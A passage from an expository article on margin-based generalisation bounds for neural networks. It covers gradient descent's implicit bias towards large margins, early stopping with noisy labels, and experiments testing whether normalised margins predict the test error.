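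The claim is correct for the published theorem, and Neyshabur and colleagues accept it. It would have been wrong for the first preprint, which used the sum of the absolute values of all the weights instead of the (2,1) norm. The PAC-Bayes bound was better than the preprint's bound for dense weight matrices, which are typical of modern networks. It can at best match the published bound, which happens when all units have incoming weight vectors of equal length and all layers are alike.

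The PAC-Bayes proof remains appealing because it is simple and easy to modify. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still uses this framework and restates the bound with its product of squared spectral norms. Neyshabur and colleagues also acknowledge that neither result guarantees much. They note that Dziugaite and Roy had already used PAC-Bayes to compute much tighter, non-vacuous bounds numerically.

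Neyshabur and colleagues also compare the norm-based bounds with the classical one based on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of predictors can label in every possible way. For $L$ layers of $h$ units, the classical bound is about $Lh/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 22 for five layers of 1,000 units and 50,000 examples. The worked example's 1.6 is far lower, but only because its weight matrices are highly structured. For matrices that look random, they expect no improvement over the VC bound.

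### Limits of the theorem

Even with perfect constants, the theorem would show only that a large normalised margin guarantees a low test error. A network with a small margin might still generalise well for some other reason.

The guarantee also covers only new examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the training set. It does not cover photographs from a different kind of camera, or adversarial examples, which someone searches for by inspecting or querying the network. A network can have a test error of 5% even if there is a misclassified image very close to every test image, because those nearby images may have almost no chance of being drawn.

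The theorem guarantees low test error only if the network already has large margins relative to its spectral complexity. The proof doesn't depend on the training method, so the inequality holds even for weights picked by hand. A network trained on random labels with ten classes has a test error of about 90%, so with high probability the right-hand side must be at least that large, whatever the network's margins. Bartlett and colleagues had no analysis showing that stochastic gradient descent, applied to standard networks, returns predictors with large margins, and they list this gap among their open problems.

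## Why training beyond zero error enlarges the margin

An explanation of why training should produce large margins also began to appear in 2017. It starts from the loss, a smooth function that training minimises in place of the training error. The training error is the share of mistakes, which changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot use it to adjust the weights. The loss stays above zero even when the network classifies every training example correctly, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights long after the training error has reached zero.

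### Losses that never reach zero

With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a single score $f(x)$, the output margin is again $m=y\,f(x)$ up to a constant factor. Two common losses for one example are the exponential loss $e^{-m}$ and the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. At a margin of 5 both are about 0.0067, and at a margin of 10 both are about 0.000045. The cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for more than two classes, also decays exponentially at large margins.

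If a linear classifier $w$ gets every training example right, doubling $w$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss. No finite $w$ minimises the loss, so gradient descent keeps lengthening $w$ forever. The length doesn't affect the predictions, and the margin divided by $\|w\|$ can improve only if the direction $w/\|w\|$ changes.

The direction of $w$ changes because the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. With the exponential loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its output margin. Suppose two training points of equal length lie 0.2 and 0.3 from the boundary. Their output margins are $0.2\|w\|$ and $0.3\|w\|$, so the nearer point contributes $e^{0.1\|w\|}$ times as much. That factor is 2.7 when $\|w\|=10$ and about 22,000 when $\|w\|=100$. Late in training, the points nearest the boundary determine almost the whole update,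 which moves the boundary away from them.

The squared loss has no such tail and reaches zero at finite weights. According to Sutherland's notes, gradient descent then ends at the exact fit closest to the starting weights.

### A worked example with two points

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which makes it possible to follow training with calculus. Multiply each training point by its label, so that a classifier $w$ is right about a point exactly when $w\cdot x>0$, and let the two label-adjusted points be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their output margins are $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the total exponential loss is $e^{-w_1}+e^{-w_2}$. Under gradient flow each weight grows at the rate $e^{-w_i}$, which gives

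$$w_i(t)=\ln\!\left(e^{w_i(0)}+t\right).$$

Training starts from the weights $(3,\,0.1)$. Both are positive, so the training error is already zero, but the boundary passes very close to the second point. That point's loss is 0.905 and the first point's is 0.050, so $w_2$ initially grows 18 times as fast as $w_1$. The last column of the table gives the geometric margin, which is the smaller output margin divided by $\|w\|$.

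| Time | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Total loss | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0.955 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 3.05 | 0.74 | 0.522 | 0.237 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 2.41 | 0.123 | 0.577 |
| 100 | 4.79 | 4.62 | 0.018 | 0.694 |
| 1,000 | 6.93 | 6.91 | 0.002 | 0.706 |

The largest possible normalised margin is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$, which requires $w_1=w_2$. By time 100 the normalised margin has grown about twentyfold, and the training error has been zero throughout.

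This example converges unusually fast because it is symmetric. If we replace the first point with ten copies of itself, the largest-margin classifier stays the same, but now $w_1(t)=\ln(e^3+10t)$, and its lead over $w_2$ settles at $\ln 10\approx2.3$. The direction approaches the diagonal only because both weights grow like $\ln t$, so the lead shrinks relative to them. The normalised margin is 0.555 at time 100 and 0.651 at time one million, and it reaches 0.70 at about time $10^{49}$.

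### Linear classifiers

The same thing happens for every linearly separable training set, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved. The loss must have an exponential tail and the constant step size must be small enough, but the starting point can be anything. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\ln t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the support vector machine's solution, scaled so that the smallest score is 1. For almost every data set the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded. With the ten copies, $\hat w=(1,1)$ and the remainder tends to $(2.3,\,0)$. Gradient descent therefore converges in direction to the classifier with the largest geometric margin, even though neither the margin nor the length of $w$ appears in the loss. This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to pick some of the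 many solutions that fit the data.

The heart of the argument is short. Late in training, each update is a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the label-adjusted points that have the smallest margin. As $w$ grows without limit, the starting weights become negligible, so $w$ itself is nearly such a combination. A vector of this form satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are first-order conditions for the solution of a minimisation problem with constraints. For the problem of making $\|w\|$ as small as possible while keeping every score at 1 or more, they require

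$$w=\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_ix_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\qquad \alpha_i=0\ \text{ whenever }\ y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)>1 .$$

In the two-point example, $(1,1)$ satisfies the KKT conditions with both coefficients equal to 1. The starting direction, rescaled so that its smaller score is 1, becomes $(30,1)$. It violates the conditions because its coefficient on the first point is 30 although that point's score is far above 1. For linear classifiers the problem is convex, so any vector that satisfies the conditions is optimal.

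The gap between the current geometric margin and the largest possible one shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, while the loss falls like $1/t$. Halving the gap therefore means roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why test accuracy can keep improving when the training loss is already tiny. The loss on held-out examples may rise even if the number of mistakes is falling, because the logistic loss on a misclassified example is roughly the magnitude of its negative score, which grows with $\|w\|$.

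Telgarsky had earlier reached a similar result for boosting, which in effect minimises an exponential loss by changing one weight at a time. In 2013 he showed that, with small enough steps, boosting finds the largest margin relative to the sum of the absolute weights, the normalisation that Schapire and colleagues had used. Ji and Telgarsky's *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018) covers gradient descent on data that no linear classifier can separate. Gradient descent then approaches a fixed ray that is generally offset from the origin. The offset is the best finite fit to the data that remain after the separable part is removed.

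A year later Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, showed that with a constant step size the direction converges at the rate $\ln n/\ln t$ for $n$ examples, which can't be improved. With a much more aggressive step schedule, the rate becomes $1/t$. So convergence is slow because the gradients shrink along with the loss, and larger steps can make up for this. In the example with ten copies, dividing the flow's speed by the current loss reduces the time needed to reach a margin of 0.70 from $10^{49}$ to about 230 without changing the path.

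### Homogeneous networks

The central result for deep networks comes from Lyu and Li (2019), *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They assume that the network is homogeneous of power $L$, that the loss has an exponential tail, and that at some moment the total training loss falls below a threshold low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. For the exponential loss the threshold is 1, and the two-point example starts below it, at 0.955. The analysis covers training from the moment the loss is below the threshold.

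The quantity of interest is the normalised margin from Sutherland's notes, the smallest output margin divided by $\|w\|^L$. This normalised margin can dip for short periods, so Lyu and Li follow a smoothed version. With $\mathcal L$ for the total exponential loss, it is

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\ln(1/\mathcal L)}{\|w\|^L}.$$

The smoothed margin $\tilde\gamma$ is at most $\ln n/\|w\|^L$ below the normalised margin, so the difference vanishes as the weights grow. At time 100 in the two-point example, $\tilde\gamma$ is 0.602 and the normalised margin is 0.694.

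Under gradient flow $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases. To see why, split the movement of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. If the weights only lengthened, every output margin would grow like $\|w\|^L$, and its ratio to $\|w\|^L$ would stay constant. Homogeneity implies that the flow lengthens the weights at a rate given by

$$\frac12\frac{d\|w\|^2}{dt}=L\sum_i m_i\,e^{-m_i}\;\ge\;L\,\mathcal L\,\ln\frac1{\mathcal L}.$$

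The total rate at which the loss falls is the squared speed of the weights, which is the squared lengthening speed plus the squared turning speed. Combining the two facts gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\tilde\gamma\;\ge\;L\left(\frac{d}{dt}\ln\|w\|\right)^{-1}\left\|\frac{d}{dt}\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is positive whenever the direction is changing. Any turning therefore raises the smoothed margin.

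Lyu and Li prove a corresponding result for ordinary gradient descent, but only for networks whose output is a twice-differentiable function of the weights. This excludes ReLU networks, for which they prove only the gradient-flow result. They also show that every direction the weights repeatedly approach satisfies the KKT conditions of the deep version of the margin problem, which is to minimise $\|w\|$ while keeping every training margin at least 1.

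The 2017 theorem divides the margin by the spectral complexity, while Lyu and Li divide it by $\|w\|^L$, but an inequality links the two results. The product of the spectral norms is at most $(\|w\|/\sqrt L)^L$, so the margin divided by that product is at least $L^{L/2}$ times the margin divided by $\|w\|^L$. For five layers the factor is about 56. Growth in Lyu and Li's normalised margin therefore raises a lower bound on the margin divided by the product of the spectral norms and, through the Lipschitz inequality, on the input margin. Either of these can still fall during training, but not below its bound.

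Lyu and Li tested the prediction by training convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin kept growing after the network had fitted the data, but it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. The training loss was then below $10^{-800}$, which is too small for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic to represent. Longer training also noticeably increased the Euclidean distance from both training and test images to the boundary.

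### Whether the weights settle on a direction

A network whose weights grow forever might also keep changing its predictions forever. Lyu and Li could not rule this out, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function, based on the Mexican hat surface, on which gradient flow circles endlessly without settling on a direction. If networks behaved like that, their measured margins would depend on when training stopped.

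Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that homogeneous networks made of standard layers don't behave like that. These networks are definable functions, which cannot oscillate without end, and the Mexican hat function is not definable. When gradient flow trains a definable homogeneous network on two classes, starting from a point of perfect training accuracy, the direction of the weights traces a path of finite length and so converges. The result holds for networks of any width and places no other condition on the starting weights.

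The normalised margin of every training example therefore converges. This matters for the 2017 theorem because its margin term depends on the whole distribution of margins, not just the smallest. For networks whose gradients change without jumps, which again excludes the ReLU, the 2020 paper also shows that the gradient and the weights end up pointing along the same line. It uses this alignment to show that training maximises the margin for deep linear networks and, with an extra assumption, for certain two-layer networks.

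In the experiments on simple synthetic data, the predictions of a two-layer network with 10,000 units changed considerably during long training after it first reached perfect accuracy. On CIFAR images, the normalised margins levelled off for a homogeneous version of AlexNet and also for a DenseNet, which falls outside the theory because it has added constants and skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it).

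### Networks that are not homogeneous

Ji and Telgarsky left the DenseNet case as an open problem. Cai, Zhou and colleagues solved a large part of it in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025). They call a network near-homogeneous if its departure from homogeneity grows more slowly than the leading part of its output. For example, a network with a single weight $a$ and a score of $a^2+a$ is near-homogeneous. The two terms are equal at $a=1$, but the square is a thousand times larger at $a=1{,}000$. Training makes the weights grow, so the leading part makes up a growing share of the output.

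The same conclusions then hold as in the homogeneous case. A modified normalised margin keeps increasing, the weights converge in direction, and the limit satisfies the KKT conditions of a margin problem that involves only the leading part of the network. The KKT result requires the network to be continuously differentiable. For gradient descent with discrete steps, the network must be twice differentiable, but the step size can be arbitrarily large as long as the loss is already low enough.

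The starting condition is stricter for near-homogeneous networks. The training loss has to fall below a threshold that depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity, so classifying every example correctly may not be enough. Cai and colleagues show that these networks can satisfy the condition if their leading part can separate the data, but their proof that training from zero weights satisfies it covers only one two-layer example.

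The result covers networks with added constants, skip connections and smooth activation functions such as GELU. These include residual networks of up to 152 layers without batch normalisation. The result does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, so it excludes standard transformers.

Which margin training enlarges also depends on the training method. Soudry and colleagues had warned that Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different implicit bias. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) lists earlier analyses of Adam with differing results. One found a bias towards a large margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the weights, and others found a bias towards a large margin relative to the largest single weight. For a linear classifier, the second kind of margin is the distance to the boundary, measured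 by the sum of the absolute changes to the input's coordinates. Anyone who claims that training "maximises the margin" therefore has to specify both the training method and the norm.

### A limit that need not have the largest margin

For linear classifiers, only the best solution satisfies the KKT conditions. For networks the constraints are not convex, so a solution can satisfy the conditions without being the best, just as a function can be flat at a point that is neither its highest nor its lowest. Lyu and Li thought that convergence to a KKT point was perhaps the best one could hope for without further assumptions.

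*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows with a small example how much this leaves open. The network has one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and the data are two points with the same label, $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$. Suppose that initially the first unit has a positive output weight and is active on both points, while the second is active on neither. An inactive unit has no gradient, so only the first unit's weights change. Gradient flow converges to the direction in which the first unit has incoming weights $(0,2)$ and outgoing weight 2.

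This solution gives both points an output margin of 1 with a squared weight norm of 8, so its normalised margin is $1/8=0.125$. If each unit handled one point, a squared norm of about 3.88 would give the same output margin, and the normalised margin would be 0.258. Gradient flow thus ends with less than half the largest margin. The limit is not even a local optimum, because an arbitrarily small change that uses the second unit reduces the norm. Standard random initialisation produces the bad starting condition with a fixed positive probability.

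The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. If the second coordinate of both points is 0.01 instead of $\tfrac14$, the two points lie almost opposite each other and the limit has only 2% of the largest margin. Moving the points slightly does not remove the shortfall.

Vardi and colleagues also found cases in which gradient flow does better. With fully connected linear networks of any depth, it reaches the largest margin. With a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, it reaches at least a local maximum of the margin if, in the limit, no hidden unit has an input of exactly zero on any training point. For three or more layers they give counterexamples even under that condition, though these use a special architecture and hand-picked starting weights. Their results don't show how often ordinary training of large networks falls short. Sutherland's informal judgement, given in notes, is that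 such training "usually" reaches a local maximum.

### How long it takes, and for which labels

In Lyu and Li's analysis, the norm of the weights grows like $(\ln t)^{1/L}$, so the time needed to reach a given norm is exponential in the $L$-th power of that norm. Doubling the norm of a five-layer network multiplies $\ln t$ by 32. If the network reaches some norm after 1,000 units of time, it reaches twice that norm after about $10^{96}$. Larger steps shorten this time enormously, as they did for linear classifiers, but standard training with a fixed number of epochs still stops long before the limit. Telgarsky writes in his lecture notes that theory covers gradient descent close to the starting weights and very late in training, "whereas practice seems to lie somewhere between".

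The results also assume almost nothing about the data. Lyu and Li require only that the network classify its training set correctly, and to show that this is realistic they cite the experiment in which networks fitted random labels. The normalised margin of a homogeneous network therefore rises whether it has fitted random labels or true ones. Margin growth after zero error cannot by itself explain why the network trained on true labels generalises and the other does not.

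Training raises the margin towards a maximum that depends on the inputs and their labels. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, gives a two-step explanation of why linear classifiers generalise: gradient flow converges to the classifier with the largest margin, and margin bounds then guarantee a low test error. The second step works only if the data can be separated with a large margin. Sutherland gives a version of the bound for margins measured on the training set, in which a linear classifier with geometric margin $\rho$ has a test error of at most about $4R/(\rho\sqrt n)$, where $R$ is the typical length of an input. If 40,000 inputs of length 1 have random labels from two classes, every classifier has a test error of about 50%, so with high probability no linear classifier can separate them with a margin above about 0.04.

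### When stopping early is better

If labels are partly random, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, and fitting every training label means fitting the noise. Telgarsky and his co-authors (Wu et al., 2025) worked out how this affects the case for large margins in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*.

The analysis covers a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the label of an input $x$ is $+1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-w^*\cdot x})$ for some true weight vector $w^*$. The signal is weak enough that a constant share of labels differs from the best possible prediction. The inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so a linear classifier can still fit every training label, including the noisy ones. If gradient descent runs forever, the direction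 of its weight vector converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin.

Part of the damage comes only from the length of the weights. As $\|w\|$ grows, the classifier's predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, although the true probabilities stay in between, and its expected logistic loss on new examples tends to infinity. If training stops at a well-chosen time, the expected loss instead approaches the best possible value as the number of training examples $n$ grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. This holds for every problem of the assumed form.

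The error rate depends only on the direction, and it suffers too. Wu and colleagues prove this when the labels depend on only $k$ directions of the input, $n$ is at least a constant times $k\ln k$, and the number of dimensions is of the order of $n\ln n$. With high probability, every classifier that fits all the training labels then has a test error above the best possible one by at least a constant times

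$$\frac1{\sqrt{\ln n}} .$$

Halving this lower limit requires raising $n$ to its fourth power, for instance from a thousand examples to a trillion. So to get within a small distance of the best possible error, such a classifier needs a number of examples exponential in the inverse square of that distance. With early stopping, a polynomial number is enough. If the total variance of the inputs and the length of $w^*$ stay bounded, the error bounds for early stopping imply that the excess error falls at least as fast as $1/n^{1/4}$, up to logarithms, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many examples.

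The stopping rule is to halt as soon as the training loss falls to that of $w^*$ or a simplified version of it. One step before that point, the weights are at most twice as long as that vector. Early stopping therefore has much the same effect as an explicit penalty on long weights. With a penalty of matching strength, the two solutions never differ by more than 45 degrees in direction. The guarantee describes the best stopping time but gives no way to find it, because $w^*$ is unknown in practice. In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, stopping suitably early gave a test error close to the best possible, and the test error rose as gradient descent began to fit all the labels.

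For this kind of data, a larger margin is not always better. For large $n$, a classifier that beats the lower limit must misclassify at least one training example, so its smallest margin is negative. Training ends at the classifier whose smallest margin is largest, but that classifier has a higher test error. Fitting every label causes the higher error, because the lower limit applies to every classifier that does so, whatever its margins. Wu and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the largest-margin classifier does even worse than this limit implies, with an excess error that stays constant as $n$ grows.

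The result depends on the noise. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that with little noise and a large margin, classical theory explains why the end point of training generalises. They also acknowledge that others have found high-dimensional settings in which the largest-margin classifier fits noisy labels and still predicts well. The result does not conflict with the 2017 theorem, which allows some training examples to have margins below the threshold $\gamma$. A classifier that leaves the noisy examples unfitted and keeps a wide margin on the rest can have a better guarantee than one that fits every example with a narrow margin.

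## Whether measured margins predict which networks generalise

The 2017 theorem gives networks with larger normalised margins a better guarantee, but these guarantees are all vacuous for networks of ordinary size. Only experiments can show whether networks with larger margins make fewer mistakes on new data. Experiments that vary the data mostly support the margin explanation, but results are more mixed when the network or the training method varies.

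### The AlexNet experiments

Bartlett and colleagues trained an AlexNet, from which they had removed all normalisation and regularisation, on several data sets. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 and adjusted nothing from one data set to the next, so that differences in the margins would reflect the data. They divided each training example's output margin $m$ by the quantity that multiplies $1/\gamma$ in their theorem, leaving out logarithms:

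$$\frac{m}{R_A\,\|X\|_2/n}.$$

In the earlier worked example the divisor was about 16, so an output margin of 10 becomes 0.625. At a normalised threshold of $t$, the complexity term is $1/t$, ignoring logarithmic factors as before. Because this term depends only on $t$, whichever of two networks has fewer training examples with normalised margins below $t$ has the better guarantee at that threshold.

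In the CIFAR-10 plots described earlier, only this division separated true labels from random ones. The MNIST results fit the same pattern. With true labels, the normalised margins are much larger than those for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, since many methods reach about 1% test error on MNIST. With random labels, the same images give the smallest normalised margins of the four cases, slightly smaller than those for CIFAR-10 with random labels.

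Bartlett and colleagues also followed the AlexNet through training on CIFAR-10. The product of the spectral norms closely tracked the generalisation gap, with both true and random labels, while the Euclidean norm of the weights did not. But the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off. When they divided it by the margins, the curve declined instead. The distribution of normalised margins stabilised although the weights kept growing, which fits the directional convergence that Ji and Telgarsky proved three years later.

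Two findings are harder to interpret. The first concerns CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where the normalised margins with true labels look about as bad as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues note that the test error on CIFAR-100 was also large. Still, the margins barely distinguish a network that has learned something about real categories from one that has only memorised noise. They should be comparable despite the different numbers of classes, because the theorem doesn't depend explicitly on that number.

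Weight decay, which penalises large weights, did not visibly change the normalised margins at any of the several strengths tried, probably because smaller weights also produce smaller scores. It hardly changed the test error either, which is consistent with the margin explanation. Bartlett and colleagues left open how to design a regulariser that would increase the normalised margins.

These experiments rely on comparing plots by eye, and most of the variation comes from the data. They show that normalised margins reflect, at least roughly, how hard a set of labels is to fit, but not that margins can identify which of two networks trained on the same labels generalises better.

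### Predicting the gap from several layers

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, took up that question with 756 trained networks. They measured margins as distances to the boundary, which they estimated by dividing the output margin by the rate at which it changes:

$$d_l(x)=\frac{f(x)_y-f(x)_j}{\left\|\nabla_{x^l} f(x)_y-\nabla_{x^l} f(x)_j\right\|_2}.$$

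Here $j$ is the highest-scoring wrong class and $x^l$ is the output of layer $l$, with $x^0$ being the input. The quantity $d_0$ estimates the Euclidean input margin. For later layers, $d_l$ estimates how far the layer's output would have to move to change the predicted class.

The formula is exact for a linear classifier. For other networks its estimate can be too high or too low, because it uses only the slope at the data point. The earlier one-input network has a score equal to $x$ up to $x=20$ and a slope of 10,000 after that. At $x=10$ the estimate is 10, which is the true distance to the boundary, whereas the Lipschitz guarantee was 0.0005. At $x=30$ the estimate is again about 10, but the boundary is 30 away.

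Distances in a hidden layer also depend on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged, but makes distances measured between the two layers ten times larger. Jiang and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the spread of that layer's outputs over the training set (the square root of the summed variances), rather than by a norm of the weights.

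They then summarised the distances of the correctly classified training examples with five numbers per layer: the median, the two quartiles and an upper and a lower limit for typical values. Four layers (the input and three hidden ones) gave 20 numbers per network. A linear regression predicted the generalisation gap from the logarithms of these numbers.

The networks came in three groups. The first consisted of 216 nine-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with gaps from 1% to 35%. They differed in width, weight decay, batch normalisation, data augmentation and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and some were trained with 20% of the labels corrupted. The other two groups were residual networks with 32 layers, 216 trained on CIFAR-10 with gaps from 6% to 13.5% and 324 trained on CIFAR-100 with gaps from 1% to 75%.

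The table shows the adjusted $R^2$, the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains, corrected for the number of predictors.

| Measurements used | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised margins at four layers | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| The same margins, not normalised | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Normalised margins at the best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
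| Output margins normalised as in the 2017 theorem | 0.73 | – | – |
| Input margins estimated from the network's gradients | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The margins of Bartlett and colleagues leave 27% of the variation unexplained, compared with 6% for the four-layer margins, so their typical error is about twice as large. The comparison is not quite fair, because they supply five numbers per network and the four-layer margins supply 20. But the method of Jiang and colleagues still leaves only 11% unexplained when limited to its four best numbers. Jiang and colleagues left out the spectral margins for residual networks because it was unclear how to apply the 2017 bound to them. They also acknowledge that the theorem was meant to give an upper limit, not an accurate estimate.

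The result most relevant to adversarial examples is the poor one for input margins. Jiang and colleagues fitted the measure in the last row, which comes from Sokolic and colleagues (2016), on 90% of the networks. When they used it to predict the other 10%, it did worse than always guessing the average gap. They also plotted their own distances for three convolutional networks with nearly perfect training accuracy and test accuracies of 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. From the worst network to the best, the margins in the hidden layers grew, but those at the input shrank slightly. The margins that best predict generalisation are therefore not the ones that protect against small changes to the input.

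The strength of this evidence depends on which networks were used to test the fit. In the 90/10 test, the four-layer margins still reached an $R^2$ of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96. But Jiang and colleagues trained every convolutional configuration twice and every residual one on CIFAR-10 three times, so with random splits, most held-out networks share their settings with a network used for the fit. They also fitted the regression coefficients separately for each group, so the result does not give one formula for all networks.

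A network can also have a small gap and a high test error, as when its training accuracy is 13% and its test accuracy is 12%. To obtain small gaps, Jiang and colleagues regularised some networks so strongly that their training accuracy fell. The regression therefore had to distinguish networks that fit their training data from those that did not, as well as good fits from bad ones.

### When larger margins come with higher test error

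The oldest objection to margin explanations comes from boosting. In 1999 the statistician Leo Breiman designed a boosting algorithm called arc-gv that maximises the margin. In one example, it achieved larger margins than standard boosting across the whole training set but had a higher test error. Breiman concluded that "if we try too hard to make the margins larger, then overfitting sets in". Reyzin and Schapire replied in 2006 that comparisons of margins must account for the complexity of the classifier, which is also why researchers normalise margins in neural networks.

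Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, looked for the same effect with normalised margins. They trained a network with five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 after randomly permuting 10% of the labels. One version had 50 channels per layer and about 93,000 weights, and another had 400 channels per layer and 5.8 million weights. In both, the test error fell and then rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, after about ten epochs in the small network. At each epoch, the researchers divided the output margins by an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, calculated from the layers' spectral norms.

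In the small network, the low margins grew throughout training, but the high ones grew only until about the tenth epoch and then shrank. The small network could fit the difficult examples only by reducing its margins on the easy ones. The share of training examples with a normalised margin below 9.8 therefore first fell and then rose, like the test error. This share was lowest at about the right time to stop training.

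In the large network, all the margins grew throughout training, even while the test error was rising, so the training margins did not indicate overfitting. The network had enough capacity to fit the wrong labels without reducing its margins on other examples.

This doesn't contradict the margin theorems, because their limit on test error also contains a complexity term. If that term is large, as Zhu and colleagues argue it is for the wide network, the test error can rise while the limit falls. But it counts against using the margin as an explanation, because the margin wrongly predicted the direction in which test error changed within a single training run.

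Zhu and colleagues divided the margins by a bound on the Lipschitz constant, without the correction factor from the 2017 theorem, so margins divided by the full spectral complexity might have behaved differently. Their results for wide networks also varied. In another experiment with 400 channels and 10% corrupted labels, the margin at the 95th percentile correctly marked both low points of the test error.

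The success with the small network depended on using the test error to choose the threshold. The curve follows the training error at low thresholds and the test error at high ones, and Zhu and colleagues chose 9.8 because the rank correlation with the test error was highest there. Someone trying to predict the test error from training data alone couldn't choose the threshold this way.

### Measures that change while the test error stays the same

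A measure that explains generalisation should have similar values for networks that generalise equally well. Zhang and Louis (2025) tested this in *Position* by making small changes to the training method. They found that many measures fail this test, and they call such measures fragile.

Their test is stricter than those in two earlier large comparisons, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues' *Fantastic generalization measures and where to find them* (2019) and Dziugaite and colleagues' *In search of robust measures of generalization* (2020). According to Zhang and Louis, such comparisons often check only whether the measure and the test error move in the same direction when a setting changes. A measure can pass this check even if it changes a thousandfold while the test error barely changes. Even so, the two comparisons found no measure that accounts for generalisation under every change of settings.

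The main example is the path norm. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, adds up the output scores and takes the square root. Zhang and Louis also divide the sum by the number of training examples before taking the root. For ReLU networks, moving a factor from one layer to the next doesn't change the path norm, so it avoids a problem that affects cruder norms.

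Zhang and Louis trained a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) on between 100 and 50,000 images of clothing from the FashionMNIST collection. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was around 100,000 for the smallest training set and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and went up and down. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it was between 100,000 and a million for small training sets and fell by four orders of magnitude as they grew. The test error was similar in all three cases. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove these differences.

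The direction of the effect can also depend on the learning rate. When Zhang and Louis trained networks using gradient descent with momentum, corrupting more of the labels lowered the path norm at a learning rate of 0.001 and raised it at 0.1. Researchers who had tried only one of these rates could have concluded that harder data produce larger norms or smaller ones, depending on the rate.

To compare measures, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. For each combination of architecture and data set, they took the median difference in the logarithm of each measure across pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. A difference of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between such runs. The table gives the median over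 the six combinations.

| Measure | Median log difference | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1 |
| Inverse of the output margin | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| Path norm divided by the margin | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms divided by the margin | 65.3 | about $10^{28}$ |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | about $10^{28}$ |

The output margin, here the value that about 10% of the training examples fall below, is fairly stable. It typically varies by about 20%, which is negligible compared with the variation in the norms. However, changing the optimiser or the learning rate put bumps or plateaus in the margin curves that the accuracy curves lacked.

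This stability is weak evidence that the margin explains generalisation, because the number of weights is perfectly stable too and can't explain why networks of the same size generalise differently. One of the stopping rules also ended training when the cross-entropy loss fell below 0.01. With two classes, a loss of 0.01 on one example corresponds to an output margin of about 4.6, so the rule pushes the runs towards similar margins. The raw output margin also can't explain generalisation, since it depends on the scale of the weights.

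The instability comes from the normaliser, which the 2017 theorem added to make margins comparable. Depth is one reason, because the normaliser includes the product of the layers' spectral norms. If each of 50 layers has a spectral norm three times as large in one run as in another, the products differ by a factor of $3^{50}$, or about $7\times10^{23}$. In the shallowest of the three architectures, the product divided by the margin typically changed by a factor of only 36 on CIFAR-10.

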